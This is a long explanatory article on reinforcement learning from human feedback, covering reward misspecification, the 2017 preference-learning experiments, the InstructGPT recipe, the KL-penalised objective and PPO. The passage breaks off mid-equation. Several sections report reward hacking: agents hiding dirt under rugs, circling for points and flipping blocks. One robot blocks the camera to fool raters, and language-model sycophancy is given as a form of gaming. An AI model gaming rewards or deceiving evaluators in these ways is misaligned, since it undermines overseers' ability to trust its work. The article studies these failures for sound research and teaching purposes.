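# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how it works, why it became the default alignment method, and how other ways of controlling model behaviour compare with it

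## The problem RLHF was built to solve

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. It was built to solve a problem older than chatbots: for much of what people want from a machine, no one knows how to write the goal down. In RLHF, people compare two things the system did and pick the better one, and training turns many such choices into a score that the system learns to raise. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this work with deep neural networks, on simulated robots and Atari games. Over the next five years, RLHF became the usual way to turn a language model into an assistant.

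Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system that acts, such as a household robot, is called the *agent*. Its *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. For example, a robot facing a wall might turn left 80% of the time and right 20%. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after an action. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, gives the example of a cleaning robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses some for breaking it. Training adjusts the policy to increase total reward, so anything the reward leaves out has no influence on the result.

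### Why written rewards go wrong

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot cleaning a table as a task with no obvious reward function. The reward has to be computed from the robot's sensors, and no sensor directly measures whether a table is clean. A camera can count visible crumbs, but if the robot is rewarded for leaving few visible crumbs, it gets as much reward for covering the mess with a napkin as for wiping it up.

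Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built nearly this situation in software. The world is a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent can vacuum up a patch and carry it to the bin, or cover it with a rug. A simple sensor gives a point for every cell it does not detect as dirty, including dirty cells under a rug. Two hand-written policies, run on 20 random layouts, received almost the same score. The one that only hid dirt averaged 24.0 points, the maximum, but disposed of no patches. The one that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 points and disposed of an average of 3.6 patches.

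Osei then trained a neural network on the sensor's reward for 500 episodes. It finished with a sensor score of 23 and nothing in the bin. No part of the training pushed it towards rugs in particular, but covering a patch takes one action while delivering it takes a long sequence of them, so random exploration finds covering far sooner. This is one small network on one layout, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it happens.

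The natural fix is a penalty, so Osei subtracted reward whenever the agent covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying some, and added recorded runs of proper cleaning to the training data. The new agent used no rugs and delivered two of the four patches. This was an improvement, but Osei had to specify both tricks in the penalty, and an office allows many more tricks than a small grid. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that is rewarded when it finds no messes. The robot might disable its own vision, or hide from people who could point out new messes.

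A reward can also go wrong by omitting something the designer cares about. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, Amodei and colleagues argue, it will probably knock over a vase standing in its path. The designer can add penalties for breaking the vase, damaging walls and shorting electrical sockets, but cannot list every possible kind of damage. Penalising any difference from the room's starting state doesn't work either, because the agent will then resist changes that other people make. The designer meant something closer to "move the box, subject to common sense", but nobody has managed to write common sense as a formula.

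Agents have found such loopholes in environments that weren't designed to contain them. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets, but not directly for progress towards the finish. The researchers assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of racing. Their agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled through them, catching fire and ramming other boats. It scored 20 percent higher on average than human players. Dharna and colleagues point out that with slightly different targets, or no lagoon, the same reward would probably not have produced the circling. A designer therefore can't check a reward function just by reading it, because the flaw may lie in how the reward interacts with the environment.

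Researchers sometimes reward a substitute for the real goal because agents reach the real goal too rarely to learn from it. In the dungeon game NetHack, winning means fetching an amulet from the bottom of a maze and getting back out, which untrained agents essentially never do. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on game score, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters. Other goals are too hard to state exactly, and Dharna and colleagues give the example of an appropriately polite tone of conversation. They connect both kinds of case with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

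Even a carefully written reward can leave out a necessary condition. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over. A fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom one and the red block to line up with the blue. Each condition is easy to miss beforehand, even though it is obvious afterwards. The DeepMind researchers add that a better algorithm makes a small mistake more serious, since a weaker algorithm might never find the loophole.

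"Be helpful" is harder still, because there is nothing to measure. Rewarding a chatbot for each word, on the theory that thorough answers run long, would encourage padding, and rewarding it for each "thank you" would encourage flattery. Newer systems still have the general problem. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) covers eight settings in which a language model can exploit a flaw in its task, five of them outside coding. It treats sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as one well-documented form of this behaviour.

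### When people can judge but cannot demonstrate

When nobody can write down the goal, a person may still be able to demonstrate it. Imitation learning copies a demonstrator's actions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations, then trains an agent on that reward. OpenAI suggested demonstrations as one remedy for the boat's behaviour, because nearly all human players try to finish the race and an agent that imitated them would too.

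A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text. Given "How do I boil an egg?", it may continue with more cooking questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model further to imitate example replies. After training on enough questions paired with good answers, it responds to the egg question with instructions.

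But demonstrations only work when someone can perform the task. Christiano and colleagues note that a person can't easily steer a robot with many joints and a body nothing like a human one. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) discuss swarms of robots. The desired behaviour is that of the whole swarm, so an expert can neither demonstrate it nor say what reward each robot should get, but can still watch two attempts and say which was better.

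Anyone can tell whether a simulated robot has done a backflip, but specifying one in a reward function is harder. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares its own method, which learns from a person's choices between clips, with a reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing. That function multiplies a measure of backward roll by a sum of smaller terms, including height with a weight of 0.3 and backward sliding with a weight of 0.05. It worked, but the flip was visibly clumsier than the one trained on less than an hour of human choices.

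Writing has the same asymmetry. Many readers who could not write a good summary of a long report can tell which of two summaries is better. Imitation also ties a model to its examples and gives it no signal when it produces something better than the demonstrator would. Krakovna and colleagues write that evaluating an outcome is often easier than specifying it, but evaluation can fail too. In the 2017 work, one agent that was supposed to grasp an object instead held its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

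### Learning from judgements before 2017

Statisticians already had a method for turning choices into scores. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of paired comparisons in which every item has a hidden score, and the gap between two scores determines how likely one item is to be chosen over the other. The scores can be estimated from comparisons alone, without anyone rating the items individually. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win.

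Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, later had people train an agent live by watching it play Tetris and sending it positive or negative signals. The agent fitted a model to those signals and then chose whichever action the model predicted would please the trainer most. By its third game it cleared more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times faster than the best agents that taught themselves. Their follow-up, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, gives the practical motive for using human trainers. Trial and error is expensive in domains such as autonomous driving, and people who know the task may know nothing about programming. TAMER already contained a learned model of human approval, but it relied on ratings of single actions rather than comparisons.

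Researchers began using comparisons in reinforcement learning around 2012. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli showed a simulated expert two short snippets of behaviour that began from the same state and asked which was closer to the target behaviour. The snippets were ten steps long on three of the four test problems and 300 steps long on the fourth, a bicycle simulator with such fine time steps that 300 of them covered only a few seconds of riding. The expert was a program that already had a good policy and favoured, with some noise, the snippet that resembled it more.

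Akrour and colleagues asked for even less. After each new attempt, the expert says only whether it beat the best one so far. Their algorithm estimates the value of an attempt as

J(u) = w · u,

where u lists the share of time the robot spent in each of a set of sensor-and-motor states, and w is a list of weights fitted to the expert's rankings. They tested it on an underpowered car that has to climb a hill and on a simulated cancer treatment, where the agent sets drug doses over twelve months to keep both tumour size and toxicity low. In both cases it took about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, which had the advantage of an expert demonstration at the start. Here too a program stood in for the person.

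These systems were small. Akrour and colleagues trained neural network policies with 37 and 397 parameters, and the learned reward was a weighted sum of a few features. Such a sum is of little use when the input is the raw image on an Atari screen. Christiano and colleagues also doubted that Wilson and colleagues' approach would extend to complex tasks or cope with feedback from real people, since its experiments had used no such feedback.

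The bigger obstacle was human time. An agent needs thousands of hours of play to get good at an Atari game, far more than a person can supervise, and some earlier systems learned only while a trainer was giving feedback. TAMER built a model of its trainer, but on tasks simple enough to learn quickly. For deep reinforcement learning, the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude. Christiano and colleagues achieved part of this saving by showing people clips instead of whole runs. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, with less than ten times the human effort. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey of the field, describes their 2017 work as an extension of existing preference methods to deep networks, which seems fair.

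### The RLHF loop and its vocabulary

The policy produces outputs, and people compare them two at a time. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which output people will prefer by giving each one a numerical score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to produce outputs that score well. The reward model can score millions of outputs that no person sees, so a modest number of human choices can guide a very long training run. As the policy changes, people can compare its newer outputs, and the reward model can learn from those comparisons too.

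A language model's outputs are replies to prompts, and training usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The *KL divergence* measures this drift. It is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Suppose the starting model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question half the time, and the trained model answers "yes" 90% of the time. The divergence of the trained model from the starting model is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

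RLHF is one of several *alignment methods*, which are techniques for getting a system to do what its designers or users intend. Some retrain the model, some alter its internal workings as it runs, and others only change the instructions it receives. A *baseline* is the established method against which researchers measure a new one. Christiano and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning with the task's true reward as their baseline, and hoped to come close to its performance using human choices alone. In later papers on controlling language models, RLHF is often the baseline.

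## The 2017 experiment: learning a reward from human comparisons

Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train agents that never see a reward. They tested the idea on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games that already had rewards, so they could hide the real reward during training and use it afterwards to measure how well each agent had done.

The RLHF loop runs as three processes at the same time. One trains the agent on the current reward model's predictions, one picks pairs of short video clips of the agent's behaviour for a person to compare, and one updates the reward model with the person's answers. The agent keeps playing while the person decides, and it receives each updated reward model when it is ready.

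This means the agent's reward keeps changing, so a behaviour that scored well an hour ago may score badly now. The researchers therefore used policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and had worked with changing rewards in earlier research. They chose advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the Atari games and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots. TRPO limits how far the policy can move in one update. Both algorithms were standard, with mostly standard settings.

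### What the raters saw

Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose the left one, the right one, "tie" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded pairs marked "can't tell". Each choice took three to five seconds on average.

For Atari, raters were told to play the game for five minutes, then pick the clip "in which better things happen". They were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, including how many lives it had left. The robot instructions were more specific. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, raters were to pick the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right, with height as the tiebreaker.

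With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, while for longer clips the time per judgement grew in proportion to the length. The researchers therefore looked for the shortest clip length at which this proportional growth began.

The researchers also had to stop the agent from learning the goal in other ways. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen. They removed the signals that end an episode, because the agent could learn that falling matters if the simulation stopped whenever the robot fell over.

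### From choices to a reward

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a score, and the scores add up to a total. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

P(1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, with video clips as the items. Equal totals give a probability of 0.5. If the first clip's total is higher by 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.731.

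People also make mistakes, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random. The probability in the example then becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.708. The probability can never rise above 0.95, however large the gap in predicted reward between the two clips.

To fit the reward model, training minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

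loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P(1 preferred) + μ₂ ln P(2 preferred)].

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose the first clip, the values are reversed if they chose the second, and both are 0.5 for a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.345 if the person picks the higher-scoring clip and 1.231 if they pick the other. Reducing the total loss raises the scores of things that often appear in chosen clips and lowers the scores of things that often appear in rejected ones, so no one has to rate individual moments.

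The allowance for random answers matters most when the model is confident and the person disagrees. Suppose the gap between the two clips' scores is 10 and the person picks the lower-scoring clip. The loss would be about 10 without the allowance but is about 3 with it, so one wrong key press can't change the model much. The allowance assumes that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which makes them wrong 5% of the time. A direct follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), found mistake rates of 5% to 10% among its own raters, which suggests the assumption was slightly optimistic. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) used simulated raters to test a reimplementation of the 2017 method and a newer method, and both often performed poorly when 10% of the answers were wrong.

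### What the formula assumes

The predictions depend only on the difference between the two totals. Because the clips are the same length, adding 5 to the reward for every moment raises both totals equally and changes no prediction. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the model's output to have an average of zero and a fixed spread.

The missing constant is harmless if every episode lasts equally long. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, shows that it can change an agent's behaviour when lengths vary. An agent that gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal will go there as quickly as it can. If each step's reward is raised by 2, the agent will avoid the goal forever, yet the formula predicts the same human choices in both cases. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers in this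 field, including Christiano's group, so often use episodes of fixed length.

They mainly object to the assumption that people judge clips by summed reward. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total because nothing bad has happened in it, but most people would probably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour in it falls short of the best possible. They collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people about a delivery van on a grid, and regret predicted those choices better than summed reward did.

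The 2017 instructions may have reduced this problem, because they told raters to judge only the events they could see in the clip. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that instructions affect answers. They trained people to judge by summed reward or by regret, and participants' choices moved towards the rule they had learned. Changing only the wording of the question also shifted choices, though not in every setting. The most common assumption is still that people judge by summed reward.

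Some sets of preferences can't be represented by scores. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers can reproduce all three choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such cycles to people judging different pairs by different qualities. It also notes that raters disagree with one another, and that pairwise choices alone can't show what types of rater made them.

### Choosing what to ask

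Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs. To choose which pairs people would compare, the algorithm drew ten times as many candidates as it needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions differed most, since people's answers on these should be the most informative.

The evidence for choosing pairs by disagreement is mixed. The researchers called the method a crude approximation, and on some of their tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that it did no better than random choice and that the ensemble slowed training, so they dropped the ensemble. But Lee and colleagues found that it clearly helped on a simulated four-legged robot.

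The system asked people for comparisons less often as training went on. In the Atari games, the first 500 comparisons were of an agent acting at random, before reinforcement learning began. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new behaviour would carry enough weight.

### How well the agents learned

The researchers compared guidance from human choices, the task's real reward, and *synthetic labels*, where a program always picks the clip with more real reward. Each label is one answer to one comparison. With 700 labels, the robots nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, although training was less stable. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task.

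On the task of controlling Ant, a four-legged robot, feedback from people worked better than feedback from the program. The instructions asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. Agents trained on a reward learned from 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes just before a reward.

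The Atari games were harder. Human raters supplied 5,500 labels per game, and the agents learned a good deal on most of them. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or come close to ordinary reinforcement learning. On Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on synthetic labels improved but never matched ordinary reinforcement learning. Human labels usually worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels.

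The clearest failure was Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks. The agent never got past the first level with human labels, but with synthetic labels it eventually came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the algorithm could learn the game. The researchers suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing to judge. In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the system "failed to work at all" on games like Qbert and Breakout.

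In the driving game Enduro, the result was reversed. An agent exploring at random almost never overtakes another car, so it gets little useful reward, and Ibarz and colleagues list its score with synthetic labels as zero. Human raters rewarded any progress towards passing a car. This let the agent learn before it could overtake, and it outperformed the same algorithm trained on the real score.

Such help can also backfire. In the follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues, raters of Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The resulting reward sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to miss the ball and get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, raters punished deaths that the game's score ignores, and the agent became passive. A person's choices can therefore express a better or worse goal than the score, not just a noisier version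 of it.

All the results with human labels come from single runs, whereas the other curves average three or five, and one of the researchers did the labelling for two of the robots. The single runs matter because reinforcement learning results vary so much from run to run. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, a programmer's account of rebuilding the 2017 system, describes settings that had seemed to work on the simplest test task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, but succeeded in only one of three further runs. The overall pattern across fifteen tasks is therefore better evidence than any one result with human labels.

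The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward existed. According to OpenAI, the backflip took about 900 comparisons, made in an hour or less of human time, while the simulated robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it. The researchers gave the feedback for these behaviours themselves and offered videos as evidence, since there was no score to report.

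### What the labels cost

An Atari run lasts 50 million timesteps. At 25 timesteps per clip, 5,500 pairs of clips cover 275,000 timesteps, or about half of one percent of the run. The researchers estimated that using a separate reward model reduces the experience a person must judge by roughly a factor of a thousand.

They calculated that a day of training on a rented machine cost about $25. Collecting 5,000 labels took about five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already so close, they argued that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

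Those figures are for one successful run. The programmer's reproduction cost about $850 in computing and took eight months instead of the planned three, including a couple of months spent on a fault in how the code normalised rewards and pixels.

### Why the feedback has to continue

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time, using synthetic labels. The robots performed considerably worse when single moments replaced clips, and making up the difference would have taken many more comparisons. Another test replaced comparisons with exact numerical scores for each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robots, where the size of rewards varies widely and is hard to predict. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

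In the most important test, the researchers gathered all the feedback at the start. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

The early clips show an agent that plays almost at random. They probably contain many missed balls and few winning shots, so a reward model can learn from them that missing is bad without learning much about winning. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that no one has judged, and the reward model must extrapolate. Leike and colleagues explain that some of these estimates are too high, and training then steers the agent towards those situations. If people are still comparing clips, the endless rally soon appears in them, loses to clips in which the agent scores, and gets a lower reward.

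Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing reward models from successful runs and using them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model, even though a finished model ought to make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. When feedback continued during training, the researchers saw temporary drops of this kind, but agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen.

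Training the original agent for longer can make its reward model less useful for training new agents. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney et al., 2023) varied how long a simulated running robot trained between rounds of labelling, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Longer training produced a better robot, but new robots trained on its finished reward model did worse. Most of the comparisons came from good running, so the reward model had little data on the clumsy way a new robot moves at first. Averaging several reward models can help. In a small two-room world, single models gave falsely high rewards to some unvisited places, and averaging five models removed the failures. All of these experiments used simple tasks and synthetic preferences.

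Continuing feedback corrects only the faults that raters can see. The agent that held its hand between the camera and an object fooled raters who were still watching. OpenAI fixed that problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

### What the paper is cited for

Researchers now cite the 2017 paper mostly in work on chatbots, although it contains no language model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), for example, lists it first among four papers supporting the statement that preference learning is central to aligning language models. The 2017 paper claimed that learning from human preferences could be scaled up affordably to the best reinforcement learning systems of the time, and the experiments support that for simulated robots and for most of the Atari games.

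Later systems kept the basic loop but changed the setting. The 2017 agents started from random behaviour, so there was no capable starting model to preserve and no penalty for drifting from one. They also took many actions within each clip, whereas language model training usually treats a whole reply as a single action. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this largely removes the difference between judging by summed reward and judging by regret.

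The goals were also much simpler than an assistant's. Except when teaching the few new behaviours, raters conveyed goals that the researchers had already written down in a sentence or two, such as moving right as fast as possible, and the researchers could use a hidden score to check whether the agent had achieved them. There is no such score for helpfulness, and two careful raters may disagree about which reply is better.

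## How RLHF trains a language model, step by step

The standard RLHF recipe for language models comes from InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's base model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people. They then trained a reward model on people's rankings of several replies, and finally used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to write replies that the reward model scored more highly. They did this with models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, still presents these stages as the canonical recipe.

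The InstructGPT paper includes the sample prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", which the researchers invented to resemble real requests. It is a convenient example to follow through the three stages.

### Learning from written answers

Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models on a test page, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. The researchers removed near-duplicates, kept at most 200 prompts per user, and made sure no user's prompts appeared in both the training and test data.

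The first InstructGPT model needed another source of prompts, because people rarely gave GPT-3 instructions. Someone who wanted baby names, for example, would type a heading and two names, then let the model continue the list. OpenAI therefore asked its contractors, about 40 people, to write instructions themselves. It had chosen them partly for how well they agreed with the researchers on how to rank outputs and which texts were sensitive.

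For the career prompt, a contractor writes a list of five ideas. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then raises the probability the model gives to each successive *token* (a word or piece of a word) in that list. The training set had 12,725 prompts, 11,295 of them from contractors. There were fewer distinct tasks than prompts, because the researchers often made several training examples from one instruction by changing the sample questions and answers that came with it.

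The model trained on this data for 16 passes. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen, but further passes improved both its reward model score and people's ratings of its replies. Accuracy at predicting what contractors would write was evidently an unreliable measure of how much they would like the model's replies.

The RLHF Book contrasts SFT, which adjusts the model token by token towards a given text, with RLHF, which works on whole replies and also teaches the model what to avoid. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), models trained only with SFT usually do worse, partly because reinforcement learning can lead a model to good replies that go beyond the demonstrations.

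### Turning rankings into a reward model

The fine-tuned model now writes several replies to the career prompt. A contractor rates four to nine of them from 1 to 7 and ranks them from best to worst. A ranking of K replies contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four replies give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The researchers collected rankings for 33,207 training prompts, which gave about ten times as many pairs, and dropped tied pairs.

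The reward model is itself a language model. The researchers took a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters and replaced its last layer, which normally scores possible next tokens, with one that outputs a single number. They trained the model with the Bradley-Terry loss that Christiano and colleagues used, applied to whole replies instead of video clips.

In the first attempt, shuffling all the pairs of replies together made the reward model overfit within a single pass through the data. With nine replies to a prompt, each reply appears in eight pairs, so the model kept seeing the same text. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step solved this. It also took less computation, because the model had to process each reply only once.

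The 6-billion-parameter reward model scored replies from policies of every size, including the one with 175 billion parameters. A larger reward model might have predicted rankings better, but its training was less stable and the reinforcement learning would have needed much more compute.

Contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so on more than a quarter of them, a different contractor might have given the reward model the opposite label. A second group, who had supplied no training data and taken no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. In a separate experiment, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 72.4% of new choices by the contractors they had learned from and 69.6% of choices by the group left out. A reward model could therefore predict a contractor's choice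 nearly as well as another contractor could.

OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness while it was collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned somewhat different priorities from the ones the researchers later used to judge the results.

### What the policy is trained to maximise

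In the Atari experiments, agents learned to exploit a reward model once people stopped comparing their newer behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues could repeat the ranking stage with new replies, but most of their comparisons came from supervised models and only some from models trained with reinforcement learning. The policy would therefore be learning from a reward model trained on few replies like those the policy produces later in training.

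RLHF for language models therefore charges the policy for moving away from where it started. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the usual objective as

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. E is the average over prompts and the replies that the policy π generates. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the SFT model, and β sets the penalty for each nat of KL divergence from π_ref.

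The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. It would still be needed for variety even if the reward model were perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply. Everyone who asked the same question about their career would get the same five ideas. The paper cites earlier work in which training on reward alone made text more repetitive and less fluent, in tasks ranging from translation to dialogue.

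With the penalty included, a short derivation gives the best possible policy. For a single prompt, the KL divergence is the sum over replies of π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so the objective is

J = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), it can go inside the logarithm:

J = −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Let Z be their sum over all replies, and divide each by Z to get a proper distribution:

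π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this into the previous line gives

J = −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β ln Z.

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. This best policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

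Suppose there are only three possible replies to the career prompt. The reference model usually gives a vague one, sometimes gives a decent one, and occasionally gives an excellent one.

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Decent | 0.2 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Excellent | 0.1 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

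With β = 1, the three products are 0.7 × 1 = 0.70, 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 1.98, gives the probabilities in the table. Halving β squares the multipliers, so the excellent reply's multiplier rises from 7.39 to 54.6.

At β = 1, the policy doesn't choose the excellent reply every time because the penalty for diverging from the reference model would outweigh the extra reward. The reference model has an expected reward of 0.4 and no penalty, so it scores 0.4. Always giving the excellent reply has a reward of 2 but a divergence of 2.30 nats, so it scores −0.30. The best policy has an expected reward of 1.02 and a divergence of 0.34 nats, so it scores 0.68.

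The formula also shows that a reply with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, so in principle RLHF only redistributes probability among replies the model could already give. But language models give nearly every string of tokens at least a tiny probability, and the formula can multiply that probability enormously. InstructGPT used β = 0.02, so if one reply scores 1 point more than another, the formula multiplies its probability relative to the other by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

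Such a factor would eliminate all variety among three replies, but real replies are far more numerous and individually far less likely. A reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and a huge number of different replies can have similar scores. InstructGPT's training also ran for a fixed number of replies, so it may not have reached the optimum.

Adding the same constant to the reward of every reply to a prompt changes nothing, because exp(constant/β) multiplies every term and cancels in the rescaling. The problem Knox and colleagues found with episodes of varying length doesn't arise if the score applies once to a whole reply and every prompt gets exactly one reply. The researchers could therefore shift InstructGPT's rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of 0.

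Korbak and colleagues note that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior belief, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the best policy is the updated belief. From this they argue that the KL term explains why RLHF works, and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for it. The equivalence is mathematically sound, but it describes the best policy, not how training reaches it. They acknowledge, for example, that it doesn't explain why reward in actual RLHF runs rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

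The formula for the best policy is impractical to compute directly because Z is a sum over every possible reply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the formula so that Z cancels, while the classic recipe approaches the best policy by trial and error.

### What PPO does

This stage used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that alternates between collecting samples from the current policy and using them to improve it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games.

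In each round of InstructGPT's training, the policy wrote replies to 512 prompts, for a total of 256,000 replies over 500 rounds. The prompts came from a set of about 31,000, all written by customers, so each came up about eight times. The reward model scored these replies, so nobody had to rank them.

The KL penalty applies at every token. Suppose the policy gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gave it 0.25. With a penalty coefficient of 0.02, the penalty is 0.02 × ln(0.5/0.25), or about 0.014. A hundred such tokens would lower the reward by about 1.4 points. The penalty is negative when the policy gives a token less probability than the reference model does, so drifting from the reference model reduces the reward only on average.

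PPO then uses the *advantage*, meaning how much better the outcome was than expected, to determine which tokens to make more likely. A total reward of 1.2 is hard to interpret by itself because it might be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. The expectation comes from a second trained network, the *value network* or critic, which reads the prompt and the reply so far and predicts the reward still to come. Training reduces the squared error of its predictions. In InstructGPT, the value network began as a copy of the reward model.

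Imagine that the policy has written three good career ideas and the value network predicts a reward of 0.8. The fourth idea merely repeats the first, and the prediction falls to 0.3. PPO can attribute this loss to the repeated idea, even though the reward model scores only the finished reply. For each token t, the change is

δ_t = r_t + V(after t) − V(before t),

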